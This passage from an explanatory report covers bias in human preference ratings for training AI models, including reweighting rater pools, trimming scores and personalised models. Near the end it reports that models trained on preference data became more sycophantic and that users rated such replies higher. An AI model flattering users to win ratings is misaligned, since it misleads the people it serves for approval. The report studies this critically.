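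Raj also tested whether age, gender, region, education, politics or fluency in English predicted how people used the scale. Only gender did so reliably, and it explained just 1.8% of the variation in leniency. Developers therefore cannot adjust scores by demographic group instead of by individual. But two groups can use a scale identically and still prefer different answers, so the result is little evidence for or against similarity bias.

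The adjustment made predictions worse for 28% of raters. Pulling raters towards the average hurts predictions most for those with unusual habits and few ratings. Raj recommends checking whether these raters come disproportionately from minority groups.

### Balancing and reweighting the pool

If two groups favour their own styles equally strongly, equal numbers from each cancel the leaning. A developer who already has an unbalanced dataset can approximate this by giving each rater the weight

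w = (group's share of the target population) / (group's share of the pool)

Suppose the pool with 70% style A writers is reweighted to match a target population that is evenly split. Style A writers get a weight of 0.5/0.7, or 0.71, and style B writers get 0.5/0.3, or 1.67. Weighting lowers style A's win rate from 54% to 50% and the reward gap from 0.16 to zero. If 60% of the target population writes in style A, the weights are 0.86 and 1.33, and a gap of 0.08 remains, which this approach treats as a legitimate majority taste.

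Reweighting makes the data less precise. In the evenly split example, 10,000 weighted votes are as precise as about 8,400 unweighted ones. If only 5% of the pool wrote in style B, each of their votes would get a weight of 10, and the 10,000 votes would be as precise as about 1,900 unweighted ones. In a pool of 40 people, two raters would then represent half the population, and the weights would amplify their personal quirks. Recruiting more style B writers avoids this, and it is the only option if the pool has none.

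*Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (Eckman, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested a simple form of reweighting that copies the labels of under-represented raters. The researchers simulated two equally common types of people, one more likely to call a tweet offensive. When the stricter type supplied only three of the nine labels on each tweet, they counted those three labels twice.

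A classifier trained on the unbalanced labels gave misleading probabilities, and the error grew as the two types differed more. Reweighting the data by copying labels made the probabilities almost as accurate as those from a classifier trained on a balanced pool. But all the classifiers identified offensive tweets about equally well, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the imbalance. For hate speech, which was much rarer in the data, reweighting did not help overall, though it showed signs of helping on the most ambiguous tweets.

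The simulation assumed that the researchers knew everyone's type and the population's true mix. Official statistics can supply the mix for age or region, but not for writing habits such as using short sentences or hedging a lot, so a developer would have to survey the target users. Balancing by age and gender is easier, but it may leave writing style as unbalanced as before.

The biases may also fail to cancel in a representative pool. In the earlier example, style A writers favoured their own style by 0.6 and style B writers favoured theirs by 0.2, so the gap would be zero if style A writers had about 25% of the total weight. Weighting the raters this way makes sense if the developer regards both preferences as errors, but not if the aim is to give each person in the population an equal say.

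Sports panels use a simpler remedy and drop the highest and lowest scores. Krumer and colleagues found that after freestyle skiing adopted this rule, favouritism towards compatriots mostly became too small to detect. Judges gave compatriots 0.10 points less than the rest of the panel did in men's events and 0.21 points more in women's. These are scores before trimming, so the judges themselves had become less biased, perhaps because the published results now marked the dropped scores. The panels also grew from five judges to six, which might have made some difference.

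Trimming does not work for choices between two answers. If five raters vote 3 to 2, dropping one vote from each side leaves 2 to 1, so the same answer still wins. With graded scores, trimming could discard the minority's view when most raters share a leaning.

### Personalised models

A developer can also train a model to suit each user instead of combining everyone's preferences. A majority with style A then no longer decides how the model writes to a user with style B. But if someone prefers bad advice because it sounds familiar, a personalised model can learn to give it to them.

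Kirk and colleagues tested this approach in PRISM-X with 530 people from 52 countries who had contributed to the original PRISM dataset two years earlier. Each person talked to four models without knowing which was which. Three were versions of the same small Llama model: one unchanged, one trained on the pooled PRISM preferences, and one trained on the same data with an added representation of each person's tastes. The fourth was a Llama model with a description of the user in its instructions.

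| Model | Chosen as best opening reply | Rating compared with the unmodified model (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with individual preferences | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Trained on pooled preferences | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Unmodified | 22.0% | – |
| Given a description of the user | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Most of the improvement came from training on PRISM at all. Adding individual preferences raised ratings by only about 1.5 points and did not significantly change which model people ranked first after a longer conversation. Either people's tastes overlap a lot, or each person had too few conversations to learn from. The two trained models also differed in training method, so personalisation may not account for all of the 1.5 points. A cleaner test would give some people a model trained on somebody else's tastes.

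Both trained models wrote longer replies, and an AI grader rated them as more sycophantic and more inclined to act like a friend. People also tended to choose longer opening replies: the odds of picking a reply were 1.57 times as high for every 100 characters of extra length. Among conversations of the same length, people rated the more sycophantic ones higher. Personalisation treats these preferences as tastes to satisfy, but Kirk and colleagues warn that satisfying them may not serve users well in the long run.
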